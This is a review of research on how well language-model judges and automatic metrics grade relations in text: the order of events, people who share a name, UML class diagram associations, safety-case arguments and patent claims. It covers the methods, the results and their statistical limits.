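GPT-4o-mini averaged 64.2 when it read the whole summary and 50.5 when it checked the facts separately, so decomposition removed the information it needed. The whole-text judge also did better when the events were more thoroughly shuffled. FActScore stayed at chance at every level of shuffling, even when almost all the events were in the wrong order, and did slightly worse than counting shared words.

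Reading the whole text helped only partly, since even the best judge ranked the shuffled summary higher more than a third of the time. Zheng, Lapata and Pan also say the judges are robust to rephrasing, because they gave rephrased summaries much the same scores as the originals. This is weak evidence, because a judge that hardly notices the order of events would also give them similar scores.

### DoveScore

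The researchers' own method, DoveScore, keeps decomposition but adds a check on order. It has three steps:

1. A model splits the text into events, which have a place in time, and descriptive facts, which don't.
2. It checks each one against the source.
3. It sorts the correct events twice, once as the source orders them and once as the text does, and computes the shuffle degree between the two lists.

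The score combines these results:

DoveScore = α × E × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × D

E is the share of events that are correct, D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are events. Suppose the incident report also correctly states that the valve has a spring. Then α is 0.75, E and D are both 1, and the swapped version scores 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.75, whereas FActScore would give it 1.

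With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore had an average AUC of 65.3 on MontageLie. Zheng, Lapata and Pan emphasise that this is more than 8 points above the other methods that check a text in small units. But it is only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and DoveScore did slightly worse on the extreme level (57.9 against 58.6). Its main advantage over asking the model directly is that it separates errors of fact from errors of order.

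The shuffle degree also counts all misplaced pairs equally, regardless of their importance, and this weakness matters more in technical documents than in stories. A ten-step procedure has 45 pairs of steps, so swapping two neighbouring steps gives a shuffle degree of 1/45, or about 0.02, which is below even MontageLie's extreme level. The order part of DoveScore would still be 0.98, even if the two steps were "cut the power" and "open the cabinet" and swapping them made the procedure dangerous.

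### How far MontageLie applies to technical documents

MontageLie uses stories as its sources and tests only one relation, the order of events, from which readers infer causes. Order also matters in an incident report or a maintenance procedure. But a patent claim mostly states its connections explicitly, so a fact-by-fact checker has at least a chance of catching a wrong one. GPT-4's modest results on logical linkage in patent claims suggest that stated relations can be difficult too, although the judge in that test graded whole claim sets without splitting them into separate facts.

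The whole-text judges in MontageLie date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a leading model when the study appeared, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would detect a changed sequence. FActScore's result depends less on the model, because even a perfect checker must give two texts the same score once they have been reduced to the same list of facts. A better model could help only when splitting the text, by writing facts that keep the order, such as "the pressure rose after the valve opened".

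### Two people with one name

Decomposition can also hide whether facts are about the same thing. Chiang and Lee give the example of a biography of "Dick Hanley" written by Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model. It combines the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, with the death year of an American football figure of the same name, 1970. Wikipedia supports every fact, so FActScore gives the biography 100%, although it describes a man who never existed.

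Chiang and Lee's correction, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. For Dick Hanley, either the birth date or the death date must then fail the check.

The researchers had models write biographies for names that several people share, and hired three annotators to grade 300 of them:

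| Writer | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure and lower on the second. Llama was good at copying sentences from the retrieved pages, which kept the individual facts correct, but it was worse than Tulu at separating people with the same name. All the names in the test were ambiguous, so the drops in score would be smaller for ordinary biographies.

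An automatic version, which used GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT as judges, ranked the three writers in the same order as the human grading. But it measured a 9-point drop for Llama, compared with 16 in the human grading, so it missed almost half the effect.

The same mistake is easy to make in an engineering report about a plant with two relief valves. If the report combines one valve's pressure rating with the other's inspection date, both facts are in the plant's records, but neither valve has that combination.

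D-FActScore still doesn't check how the facts are related. Chiang and Lee give an example it would pass: because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million. Both facts are true, but the first is not the reason for the second.

### Tests with newer judges

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, looked for lost relations in text by GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model rewrote news articles as stories told by an assigned narrator, and the other two judged the result. Two of the faults in the study are also in the table of relations. In "causal fading", the story drops the link between a stated cause and its effect, as when "died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths". In "role reversal", the perpetrator and the victim change places. In a third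 fault, the "vanishing actor", the story leaves out the person responsible for a harmful act.

Of 1,445 stories, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article when checked claim by claim, but a judge found at least one of the three faults in 34.0% of those 562. This supports the view that checking facts one by one misses faults, but how often it does so is very uncertain, because both judges agreed on a fault in only 27 of the 562 stories (about 5%).

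When three of the researchers relabelled 50 disputed cases, they disagreed mainly about whether the narrator's perspective justified the change. That question rarely arises with technical documents, which have no narrator whose perspective could justify leaving out a cause.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether judges change their verdict when an edit changes the quality they are supposed to measure. On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), still missed 44% of the edits that should have mattered. The edits were not limited to relations, so the study can't show whether relations are harder to judge than other content.

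*C2-Faith* (2026) comes closer to testing dependence between statements. The researchers replaced one step in a chain of reasoning with one that didn't follow from the earlier steps. A DeepSeek model was best at recognising the faulty step when asked about it directly, while OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) was best at locating it in the full chain. Every step in the first task was faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The second task is closer to reviewing a document, since nobody tells the reviewer where to look.

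### Checks that include relations

One remedy is to keep the context attached to each fact. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For a more complex fact, it adds qualifiers, which can give the fact's time, cause or place in a sequence. "The valve released steam because the pressure was high" becomes the fact (valve, released, steam) with the qualifier (cause, high pressure). If only the cause is wrong, the checker can mark the qualifier as false and still give credit for the rest.

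With open-weight judges such as Qwen3.5 and GLM-5 (both 2026), TriQua's scores for 157 biographies had a correlation of about 0.9 with human scores. However, the human scores are the share of atomic facts that people found supported. A wrong relation between true facts doesn't lower them, so this comparison can't show whether TriQua detects such errors.

A second test used short claims with the evidence supplied. The largest Qwen3.5 model had an F1 score of 86.2% when it checked each claim whole and 85.9% when it split the claims with TriQua. A smaller version scored 87.6% and 83.5%, respectively. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger attribute much of the smaller model's drop to faulty labels in the dataset and to TriQua's strictness, since it rejects a whole claim if it rejects any one detail. Splitting the claims still did not make a strong judge more accurate, so any benefit lies in showing where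 the error is.

Another approach is to write the relations into the rubric. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for GAMUT, a benchmark of everyday questions about photographs, such as how to prepare the dish in the picture. Each rubric starts as a structured description of a good answer, which can include ordered processes and relationships. Fixed rules then turn the description into simple checks. For example, a process becomes one check for each step, plus one for the order of the steps. Of the 1,813 questions, 17% need a process in the right order and 6% need an explicit relationship.

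The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. For checks of equal importance, the score is:

score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The swapped incident report would meet three checks, one for each event, and contradict the sequence check. It would score (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2, while DoveScore gives 0.67 for the same three events. For ten steps with two neighbours exchanged, the score is (10 − 2) / (10 + 2) = 0.67, while DoveScore gives 0.98. The sequence check either passes or fails, so a small but dangerous swap lowers the score as much as a complete shuffle.

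Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, both 2026 models, ranked 14 systems identically over the whole benchmark with these rubrics. This is weak evidence that either model judges order accurately, because two judges can agree and both be wrong, and most of the questions have no sequence check. The method also requires someone to know the correct order in advance.

A third approach lets an error in one part lower the scores of the parts that depend on it. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, used this to grade solutions to engineering problems with diagrams. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores eight stages separately from 0 to 10, including the assumptions, the choice of equations and the algebra. A program then adjusts each score using a graph of which stages depend on which:

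adjusted score = own score × average adjusted score of the stages it depends on / 10

Suppose three stages form a chain, and a wrong assumption scores 3 while the equations and algebra that follow from it each score 10. The plain average is 7.7. After the adjustment, all three stages score 3, and so does the average. The adjusted average is closer to how an engineer would judge a flawless calculation for the wrong situation.

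The full method was much stricter than a simpler one, in which the judge scored all eight stages in a single request and a program averaged the scores without adjustment. Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions averaged 8.0 under the simpler method, while neither of the two models tested averaged more than 4 in any subject under the full method. The adjustment may account for only part of this gap, because the full method also scores each stage in a separate request and deducts further penalties. Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between the full method and human grades, with an average error of 0.67 points. This is the most encouraging result for technical material, although the human graders were engineering students.

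All the solutions followed the same eight stages, so the researchers needed only one graph. Each patent claim or safety argument has its own graph, which a person or a model can extract for a program to use. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) describes an earlier checker that turned each answer into linked subject–relation–object facts and considered neighbouring facts when comparing answers for consistency. But if the model that extracts the graph silently corrects a reversed link, or leaves out one it can't interpret, the program will grade a graph that doesn't match the document.

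## Grading relations in diagrams, claim structures and safety arguments

Most of the evidence that judges overlook relations comes from stories, biographies and news. In technical documents the author usually draws or explicitly states each relation, which might make relations easier to grade, but researchers have rarely tested this. Of the 42 studies of software judges that He and colleagues reviewed, 27 graded program code, and the review's list of graded documents includes no design diagrams or safety arguments. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (Rahmanian, Sami and Yu, 2026) reviewed 64 studies and found that most used models to draw diagrams, while few dealt with checking diagrams for quality or consistency.

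### Reading a class diagram

A class diagram shows the kinds of things a piece of software keeps track of. It is part of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of drawing conventions for software design. Each box is a class, such as "Charging Station" or "Charging Port", and a line between two boxes is an association, such as "has".

The numbers at the ends of a line, called multiplicities, show how many of one thing can go with one of the other. A "1" beside the station and a "1..*" beside the port mean that every port belongs to exactly one station and every station has one or more ports. If a student swaps the two labels, the boxes and the line are still correct, but the diagram now means that every station has exactly one port, which it may share with other stations.

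### Ninety-two exam diagrams

The most detailed test of judges on such diagrams is *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (March 2026). In a software design exam, 92 first-year students drew a class diagram for an electricity supplier. Three teaching assistants divided the diagrams among themselves and marked each on 40 criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each criterion. Six open models from 2025 then applied the same criteria: GLM 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.1, Mistral-24B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-80B.

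The table shows how often the models' marks matched the assistants'.

| Type of criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classes | 97.5% |
| Associations | 84.7% |
| Multiplicities | 82.7% |
| Chains of connected classes | 81–82% |
| Criteria about the "Maintenance Operator" | 55–60% |

The researchers conclude that models are good at finding the parts of a diagram but weaker at the logic that connects them. The gap between classes and associations supports this, although some of the gap may exist because the class marks were easy to earn. If nearly every student drew a "User" class, a judge that always awarded the point would also score close to 100%. The study doesn't report how often the assistants gave full marks.

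The differences among the relation criteria are much less informative. The study lists ten criteria under multiplicities, and one of them had an accuracy of only 65.6%. If the 82.7% for multiplicities is the average of those ten, the other nine averaged 84.6%, the same as associations.

The study also says that models struggle with chains, such as the one from a charging port to a session to a transaction. If each link failed independently at the rate for ordinary associations, a judge would get both links in this example right about 72% of the time (0.847²), and three links right about 61% of the time (0.847³). The actual accuracy on chains was 81% to 82%, well above both figures and barely below the 84.7% for a single association, so errors did not build up along the chain.

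One model also accounts for much of the weakness on chains. On one of the two chain criteria, Gemma3-27B agreed with the assistants only 46.7% of the time, because it awarded points that they had withheld. If the reported accuracy is an average over all six models, the other five averaged about 88% on that criterion, better than their usual result on associations.

The exam text introduces the Maintenance Operator class near its end. The researchers suspect that models pay less attention to whatever comes late in a long text, and position does fit the results better than chain length. But they list only the student's diagram, the rubric and the answer format as parts of the prompt, not the exam text. The position of these criteria in the rubric, where they are numbers 38 to 40 out of 40, may therefore have mattered instead. Another possible explanation is that students ran short of time and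 drew this part in unusual ways. Moving the three criteria to the top of the rubric would show whether position matters.

### Pictures and parsed descriptions

The assistants graded from a picture of each diagram, while the models graded from a description that a program had generated from the drawing tool's data file. The program could repair some mistakes, such as a multiplicity typed into the field for the association's name, but it couldn't handle text that a student had placed freely on the page, because the file didn't record which line the text belonged to.

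An assistant looking at a diagram can see that a loose "1..*" belongs to the line beside it and award the point. If the description given to a model omits the "1..*", the model will correctly report that the multiplicity is missing, and the study will count this as an error. Five of the six models were stricter than the assistants. The researchers attribute this to an overly literal reading of the rubric, but some of the strictness may instead come from converting the diagrams into descriptions.

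The researchers also describe the models as performing close to the level of a teaching assistant. They don't report how often two assistants would have given the same mark, so the teaching assistants' level is unknown.

### Errors that cancel out in the total

GLM 4.7's total scores were closest to the assistants', with a correlation of 0.798 and an average error of 3.22 points out of 40. The researchers describe a "compensation effect", in which errors on single criteria cancel out in the total. For example, a judge that wrongly denies a student the point for an association and wrongly grants one for a multiplicity still gets the right total. The researchers suggest that models may understand a diagram as a whole even when they misjudge its details.

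This is unlikely, because a program added up the models' 40 marks, and the models never graded a diagram as a whole. The totals therefore contain no information that the separate marks lack.

The errors only partly cancelled out. GLM 4.7 disagreed with the assistants on 11.4% of marks, or about 4.6 per diagram. At one point each, these errors could change the total by at most 4.6 points. The average error in the total was 3.2 points, so at least 70% of the error remained, because most of the errors went in the same direction. Qwen3-80B gave 5.6 marks that were too low for every mark that was too high, which lowered the average student's total by about 3.5 points.

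A constant shift like this is a calibration problem, and adding points to every total would reduce it. The researchers mention a 5% adjustment, which is about 2 points on this scale. That would suit GLM 4.7, whose totals were about 1.8 points too low, but not Gemma3-27B, whose totals were 0.3 points too low. Adjusting the total would not show which associations the judge marked wrongly, and a software team building from the diagram needs to know this.

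### An earlier test with pictures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing UML Diagrams by GPT*, gave a GPT model of that period pictures of 120 UML diagrams to grade. The diagrams came from 40 students' reports, and a third were class diagrams. The researchers used pictures because converting a diagram to text can lose information, although they expected that the model might do better with text. They excluded 20 other reports with hand-drawn diagrams, which the model had trouble reading.

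They found five kinds of discrepancy between the model and human experts and concluded that the model could do the task but not yet replace the experts. Their criteria were much broader than those in the 2026 study. A class diagram was graded on four criteria, worth one point each, and none covered multiplicities, because most students had left them out. The two studies can't show how much judges improved in between, because the newer judges also had narrower criteria and were given text instead of pictures.

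### Diagrams with known faults

Human marks are an imperfect standard for testing a grader, because people disagree about diagrams. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, avoided part of this problem by borrowing a method from software testing. They took 50 class diagrams, each with a written description of the system, and made 547 faulty versions by introducing one fault of 11 possible types into each. The judges were gpt-5.3-codex, gpt-5-mini and a small open model, gemma4:e4b, each with two prompts. They had to list everything wrong with the diagram, given the description.

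The table shows how often they found some of the faults. An attribute is a property that a class records, such as a date or a price.

| Fault | Found |
|---|---|
| An attribute is missing | 62.3% |
| A class is missing | 72.6% |
| A relationship is missing | 72.8% |
| A relationship has the wrong direction or role | 76.3% |
| An irrelevant association has been added | 77.5% |
| A class from an unrelated field has been added | 95.8% |
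| An attribute from an unrelated field has been added | 97.8% |

Faults in relations were no harder to find than missing classes. This fits GPT-4's results on patent claims, where linkage was not its weakest criterion, but it seems to contradict the exam study, in which the grading of classes was almost perfect. The most likely reason is the rubric. In the exam study, the judge had a criterion to look for a class called "Charging Station". Here, the judge had no list of what the diagram should contain, so it had to infer from the description what was missing. Without a list, judges missed more than a quarter of the absent classes and over a third of the absent attributes. The two studies used different judges and diagrams, so the comparison is only suggestive.

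The figures for relations may also be too high, because a program counted a fault as found if any of the judge's complaints was worded similarly enough to a description of the fault. When Delcourt and colleagues checked this program against human labels, 14% of the matches were wrong. A complaint that an association has a vague name could resemble a statement that the same association points the wrong way, since both would mention the same two classes.

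Judges also raised many false alarms. On ten undamaged diagrams, the three models produced 428 complaints in 60 reviews. People judged 63.7% of the complaints from gpt-5.3-codex to be justified, compared with 35.5% for gpt-5-mini and 31.6% for gemma4:e4b. The first two models found nearly the same share of planted faults (87.1% and 86.6%), so a test that counted only the faults found would have scored them about equally. Such a test would also favour a judge that complains about everything, because it will hit the planted fault more often.

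People also found it hard to decide which complaints were justified. Pairs of annotators with training in software modelling gave the same label to 65% of the complaints, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.32. Judging whether a criticism is fair leaves more room for opinion than checking whether a planted fault is present.

### Safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a safety argument written out in full, together with its evidence. It is one kind of assurance case, a category that also covers security and reliability. A safety case for an air traffic control system may have more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

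Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The argument for the train's automatic brake could use these elements:

- a goal, which is a claim: "The brake stops the train before a red signal";
- a strategy, which explains how smaller goals add up to a larger one: "Argue separately about detecting the signal and stopping in time";
- a solution, which is a piece of evidence: "Results of the brake tests";
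- a context, which sets the conditions: "All weather, speeds up to 160 km/h".

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of the diagram. A "supported by" arrow leads from a goal to whatever backs it up, directly or through a strategy. An "in context of" arrow leads from a goal or strategy to the conditions under which it applies.

Suppose the engineers ran all the brake tests on dry rails. The evidence then doesn't justify a claim about all weather, even though every goal still has support, every arrow is of the right kind, and the test results are genuine. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers still write defeaters ad hoc and describe them inconsistently, which makes them hard to review. Researchers therefore have no standard collection of known defeaters for testing a judge.

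### Four models as safety reviewers

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, after converting the diagrams to structured text. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard, in order of increasing difficulty:

- comprehension: the links between claims and evidence are clear;
- well-formedness: the argument has no structural errors, such as circular reasoning or a claim without support;
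- expressive sufficiency: the wording is complete and unambiguous;
- criticism and defeat: the premises are strong enough for the conclusion, and no defeater undermines it.

Two of the three prompts required the model to write its findings as predicates, which are fixed forms with blanks to fill in. Issue(element, text) identifies a faulty element, Description(number, element, explanation) explains the fault, and Suggest(number, element, remedy) proposes a repair. The last criterion also had a form for defeaters, which in the brake example might read Defeaters(1, "the tests cover only dry rails", brake tests). No program evaluates these predicates, though they look like formal logic. They keep the model from writing vague remarks that aren't attached to any element.

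Five runs of every combination of model, case, criterion and prompt produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers worked out guidelines with a senior colleague, then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures. Informativeness was how concretely the review explained its findings, coherence was how free it was of invented content, and usefulness was how much it would help someone who develops or reviews such cases. The table shows ratings averaged across the four criteria for the prompt that included both the predicates and a worked example.

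| Judge | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The reviews were detailed but only moderately useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers and can't yet replace them.

In one of their examples, the safety case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the goal "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no evidence. Several elements in that case wrongly shared a label, and GPT-4.1 listed all the duplicates. Gemini 2.0 Flash confused two goals with the same label and reported that both lacked evidence, although one had it. All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals and duplicate labels, and sometimes invented things, such as elements that weren't in the case.

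The models found these faults without having to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A short program could list every duplicate label and every goal without support.

DeepSeek-R1's example of a defeater comes closer to the harder task. In a safety case for self-driving software, two goals rely on the same operational test logs. The model objected that the logs may not support the two goals if they don't cover both design and operation comprehensively. The objection is true, but it would apply to almost any evidence in any safety case. To show that the inference fails, a reviewer would have to read the logs and find what is missing. The models didn't have the logs or any other supporting documents, and they often reported references to such documents as faults.

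The three measures can't show whether a model detects broken inferences, because nobody had established which inferences in the four cases were broken. A review can explain an unimportant fault in detail, invent nothing and still miss the gap that makes the system dangerous. The rater could mark the review down for this only if they had found the gap independently.

The models also graded the cases themselves, from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average grades were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This measure counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, so it may overstate how far apart the models were. Even so, the grades would be little help in deciding which case needs more work.

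A researcher could test the judge better by deliberately damaging safety cases, as Delcourt and colleagues did with diagrams. For example, they could take a sound case, replace the all-weather brake tests with dry-rail tests, and check whether the judge flags only the altered link.

### Formal and substantive relations

The infusion pump and the brake illustrate two kinds of question about a relation. The document and the rules of its notation are enough to answer a formal question, such as whether a goal has any evidence, whether two elements share a label, or whether the argument is circular. A substantive question depends on the document's subject matter, such as whether dry-rail tests are good evidence for a claim about wet rails.

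Patent claims contain both kinds. A program can check that each dependent claim refers to an earlier claim that exists, and that "the processor" follows an earlier "a processor". The phone claim with the swapped components passes both checks, because it introduces the processor and the memory before referring to them. Neither check tests whether the processor should connect to the memory, which is a substantive question about the invention.

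In the July 2026 study *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding*, automatic checks ranked systems as practitioners did. A patent attorney and a researcher with a doctorate in patent law rated claim sets for 200 inventions from 1 to 5, once for structure and once for content, with a kappa of 0.67 between them. The table compares their average ratings with three automatic measures. "Pattern" is higher when claims follow the conventional form, such as semicolons between elements and references to earlier claims. "Antecedents" is the share of phrases like "the processor" that have an earlier "a processor". "Claim count" compares the number of claims with the original patent's, on a scale up to 1.5.

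| System | Experts, structure | Experts, content | Pattern | Antecedents | Claim count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' system | 4.21 | 3.89 | 0.827 | 0.478 | 0.634 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on patents | 3.62 | 3.41 | 0.684 | 0.292 | 0.531 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.43 | 3.58 | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.14 | 2.87 | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.084 |

The pattern and antecedent measures rank the four systems in the same order as the experts' ratings for structure, but claim count swaps the last two. None of the three matches the experts' order for content, where Llama-3-70B came second, ahead of the smaller model trained on patents. A larger model can evidently describe an invention well and still get the form of the claims wrong. The researchers point out that their rules don't test whether a claim is legally valid.

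With only four systems, two random rankings would have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical. The researchers had also trained their own system partly to score well on these measures. The result supports using a program to compare systems on form, but it doesn't show that the program can grade a single claim set.

Formal checks also wrongly flag errors. When the researchers scored granted patents against themselves, the combined measure gave about 85 out of 100, mainly because drafters sometimes write "the processor" in a claim when only the description has introduced one.

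### When programs fail on relations

Programs do much worse when there are several correct ways to express a relation. *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (Seibert, 2026) ran five published measures on 39 class diagrams drawn by older OpenAI models. Each measure compared each diagram with a reference, and experts had already scored the same comparisons from 0 to 1.

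Two measures were closest to the experts' scores for relationships, with an average error of 0.13. Their correlations with those scores were −0.13 and 0.05, so they were useless for telling better diagrams from worse ones. The measure with the best correlation, 0.42, gave scores that were 0.27 too high on average. Seibert concludes that the measure with the negative correlation reverses the experts' order, but a correlation of −0.13 from 39 comparisons can't be distinguished from zero.

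In one example of this difficulty, the reference diagram for an event-planning system has an association between "Event" and "Location", while a generated diagram stores the location's name and address inside "Event". The experts accepted the two as equivalent, but a program that looks for a line between the two classes will report the association as missing. Another of the measures counted the association as present because both classes were present. That is the right answer here, but the measure would also count the association as present if the student had forgotten the link.

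A language model might recognise that the two designs mean the same thing, which would make it more useful here than any of the five programs, but Seibert didn't include one in the comparison.

### Dividing the work

Several of these studies propose combining graders instead of choosing one. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* would have the model mark the class criteria, about 40% of the rubric, while assistants concentrate on multiplicities, chains and late entities. Liang, Liang and Wang (2026), in *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*, combine a measurement program called SDMetrics with expert review. The program counts classes and links and detects faults such as unused classes, and the experts examine what these measurements can't resolve.

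Liang and colleagues' results suggest that this division reflects a real difference. They had GPT-4, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 draw diagrams for three software projects and then repair the faults. The repairs removed all the unused classes and circular dependencies, which a program can detect, but fixed only 46% of the problems with relationships between classes. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only nine original diagrams.

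Taken together, the studies support a division between three graders:

| Question | Example | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document follow the rules of its notation? | Every goal has support, and every dependent claim refers to an existing one | Program |
| Does a stated relation match the source? | The claim connects the processor to the memory, as the inventor's description does | Judge, with a person checking the relations that matter most |
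| Does the relation hold in reality? | Dry-rail tests support a claim about all weather | Expert, with a judge suggesting possible objections |

The evidence is strongest for the judge's role in the second row, though it comes from diagrams, not patents or safety cases. The judges were right about 85% of the time when a criterion named the relation to look for. That is too low for relations the whole document depends on, so a person should check those. In the third row, a judge can be useful even if many of its objections are wrong, as long as the expert has time to sort through them and doesn't take a short list as proof that nothing else is missing.

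The program in the first row needs a document in a form it can read. GSN diagrams and numbered claims are close to that form, but a free-form engineering report isn't. If a language model converts the report first, any conversion mistakes will affect every later check, as the loose labels may have done in the exam study.

Knowing in advance which items to send to a person is also hard. The researchers in the exam study had assistants' marks for all 92 diagrams, and without them could not have known that the Maintenance Operator criteria were unreliable. For a new exam, the assistants would have to mark a sample, find the criteria on which the judge fails, and then test that selection on diagrams outside the sample. They should mark the sample before seeing the judge's verdicts.

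## Ranking, measuring and revising with judge scores

A sample of expert-graded documents also shows what a judge's scores are good for. Developers use these scores to rank documents, measure their quality and guide revision, and each use requires the judge to be accurate in a different way.

| Use | Example | What the judge must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Pick the best of ten drafts | Which draft is better |
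| Measuring | Send back every draft that scores below 6 | The level of the score |
| Revising | Give the judge's comments to the system that wrote the draft | Which changes would improve the draft |

A judge can rank drafts correctly and still pass bad ones, as Judge A did in the earlier example by scoring every draft one point too high.

Revision is harder because the documents change in response to the scores. Suppose the longer drafts in a collection usually describe more versions of the invention, and attorneys prefer them for this reason. A judge that only measured length would rank these drafts quite well. But if a drafting system revised its work to raise that judge's score, it could add pages of repetition without improving the draft, and length would no longer indicate quality.

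### Patent drafts scored by a judge and an attorney

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, September 2026) examines all three uses of judge scores on patent applications. Its drafting systems turned ten scientific reports into more than one hundred drafts with claims, a description and figures. The systems used 2026 models, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, either as plain chat models or as agents with a patent-drafting workflow.

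A separate judge, whose underlying model the paper doesn't name, read each draft five times. It gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the researchers averaged the runs:

- prosecution resilience: how well the application would withstand an examiner's objections;
- claim strength: how broad and enforceable the claims are, and how hard it is to design around them;
- disclosure strength: whether the description supports the claims in enough detail;
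- figure quality: whether the drawings are clear and cover the important versions of the invention;
- filing readiness: whether the package could go to the patent office.

The judge's scores were fairly repeatable, with a standard deviation between runs mostly below half a point. A patent attorney independently scored 22 of the drafts on the same criteria. Bias in the table is the judge's average score minus the attorney's.

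| Criterion | Pearson correlation | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.825 | 2.61 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure strength | 0.624 | 3.41 | +3.41 |
| Filing readiness | 0.207 | 1.57 | +1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.103 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Prosecution resilience | 0.042 | 1.58 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.717 | 1.85 | +1.85 |

The judge ranked the drafts well on figures and moderately well on disclosure. Its scores for claim strength and prosecution resilience had no detectable relation to the attorney's. With 22 drafts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.92 for figures and from −0.33 to 0.50 for claim strength, so the judge may have some ability to rank drafts by claim strength that this sample was too small to reveal. The true uncertainty is larger because several drafts describe the same invention.

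The overall score is the average of the five criteria, so its correlation of 0.717 probably comes mostly from figures and disclosure. A developer who picks the draft with the highest overall score might therefore get the best drawings but not the best claims, which determine what the patent protects.

As measurements, the scores were far too generous. On every criterion except claim strength, the average absolute error equals the bias, so the judge never scored a draft noticeably lower than the attorney did. In the judge's rubric, a 4 means significant deficiencies and a 7 means generally solid, so an error of 3.41 points on disclosure is enough to turn a 4 into a 7. Karp and colleagues saw similar leniency when GPT-4o passed three legal examination papers that the official committee had failed.

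Subtracting 3.41 from every disclosure score would make the average match the attorney's, and the scores would still rank the drafts moderately well. Subtracting 1.58 from every prosecution resilience score would also correct the average, but the scores still wouldn't show which draft is more resilient.

### A small error with a low correlation

Claim strength looks contradictory, because the judge's error was smallest on one of the criteria it ordered worst. A narrow range of scores can produce this result. Suppose an attorney and a judge score the claims in five drafts as follows:

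| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Draft 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge, average of five runs | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The average error is 0.32, and the bias and correlation are both 0. A judge that gave every draft 6.2 without reading it would have the same error and bias. The error is small because all the scores are close to 6, and the correlation is low because the one draft the attorney preferred doesn't stand out in the judge's scores.

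If the claims in the study were about equally strong, the judge had little to rank, and the low correlation is weak evidence about its ability. Across the drafting systems, the judge's scores for figures rose with the system's thinking time (a correlation of 0.79), but its scores for claims did not (0.02). Either the extra time didn't produce better claims, or the judge didn't score them higher. Adding drafts with deliberately damaged claims, such as the phone claim with the swapped components, would help distinguish these explanations.

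### Revising patent drafts with the judge's feedback

Koike-Akino and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 revise its drafts for nine inventions over several rounds. In one version, the model received the judge's report, which listed scores, weaknesses and recommendations. In the other, the researchers told it only to revise and improve the draft. The table gives the judge's overall scores at two settings of the model's reasoning effort.

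| Reasoning setting | First draft | Fourth round, without the report | Fourth round, with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

At the Instant setting, 0.90 of the 1.28 points gained came from asking for another revision, and the judge's report added the other 0.38. Scores tended to level off without the report and kept rising with it. With the report, the Instant drafts nearly caught up with the Extra High drafts revised without it, which would be a useful saving if the scores reflected quality.

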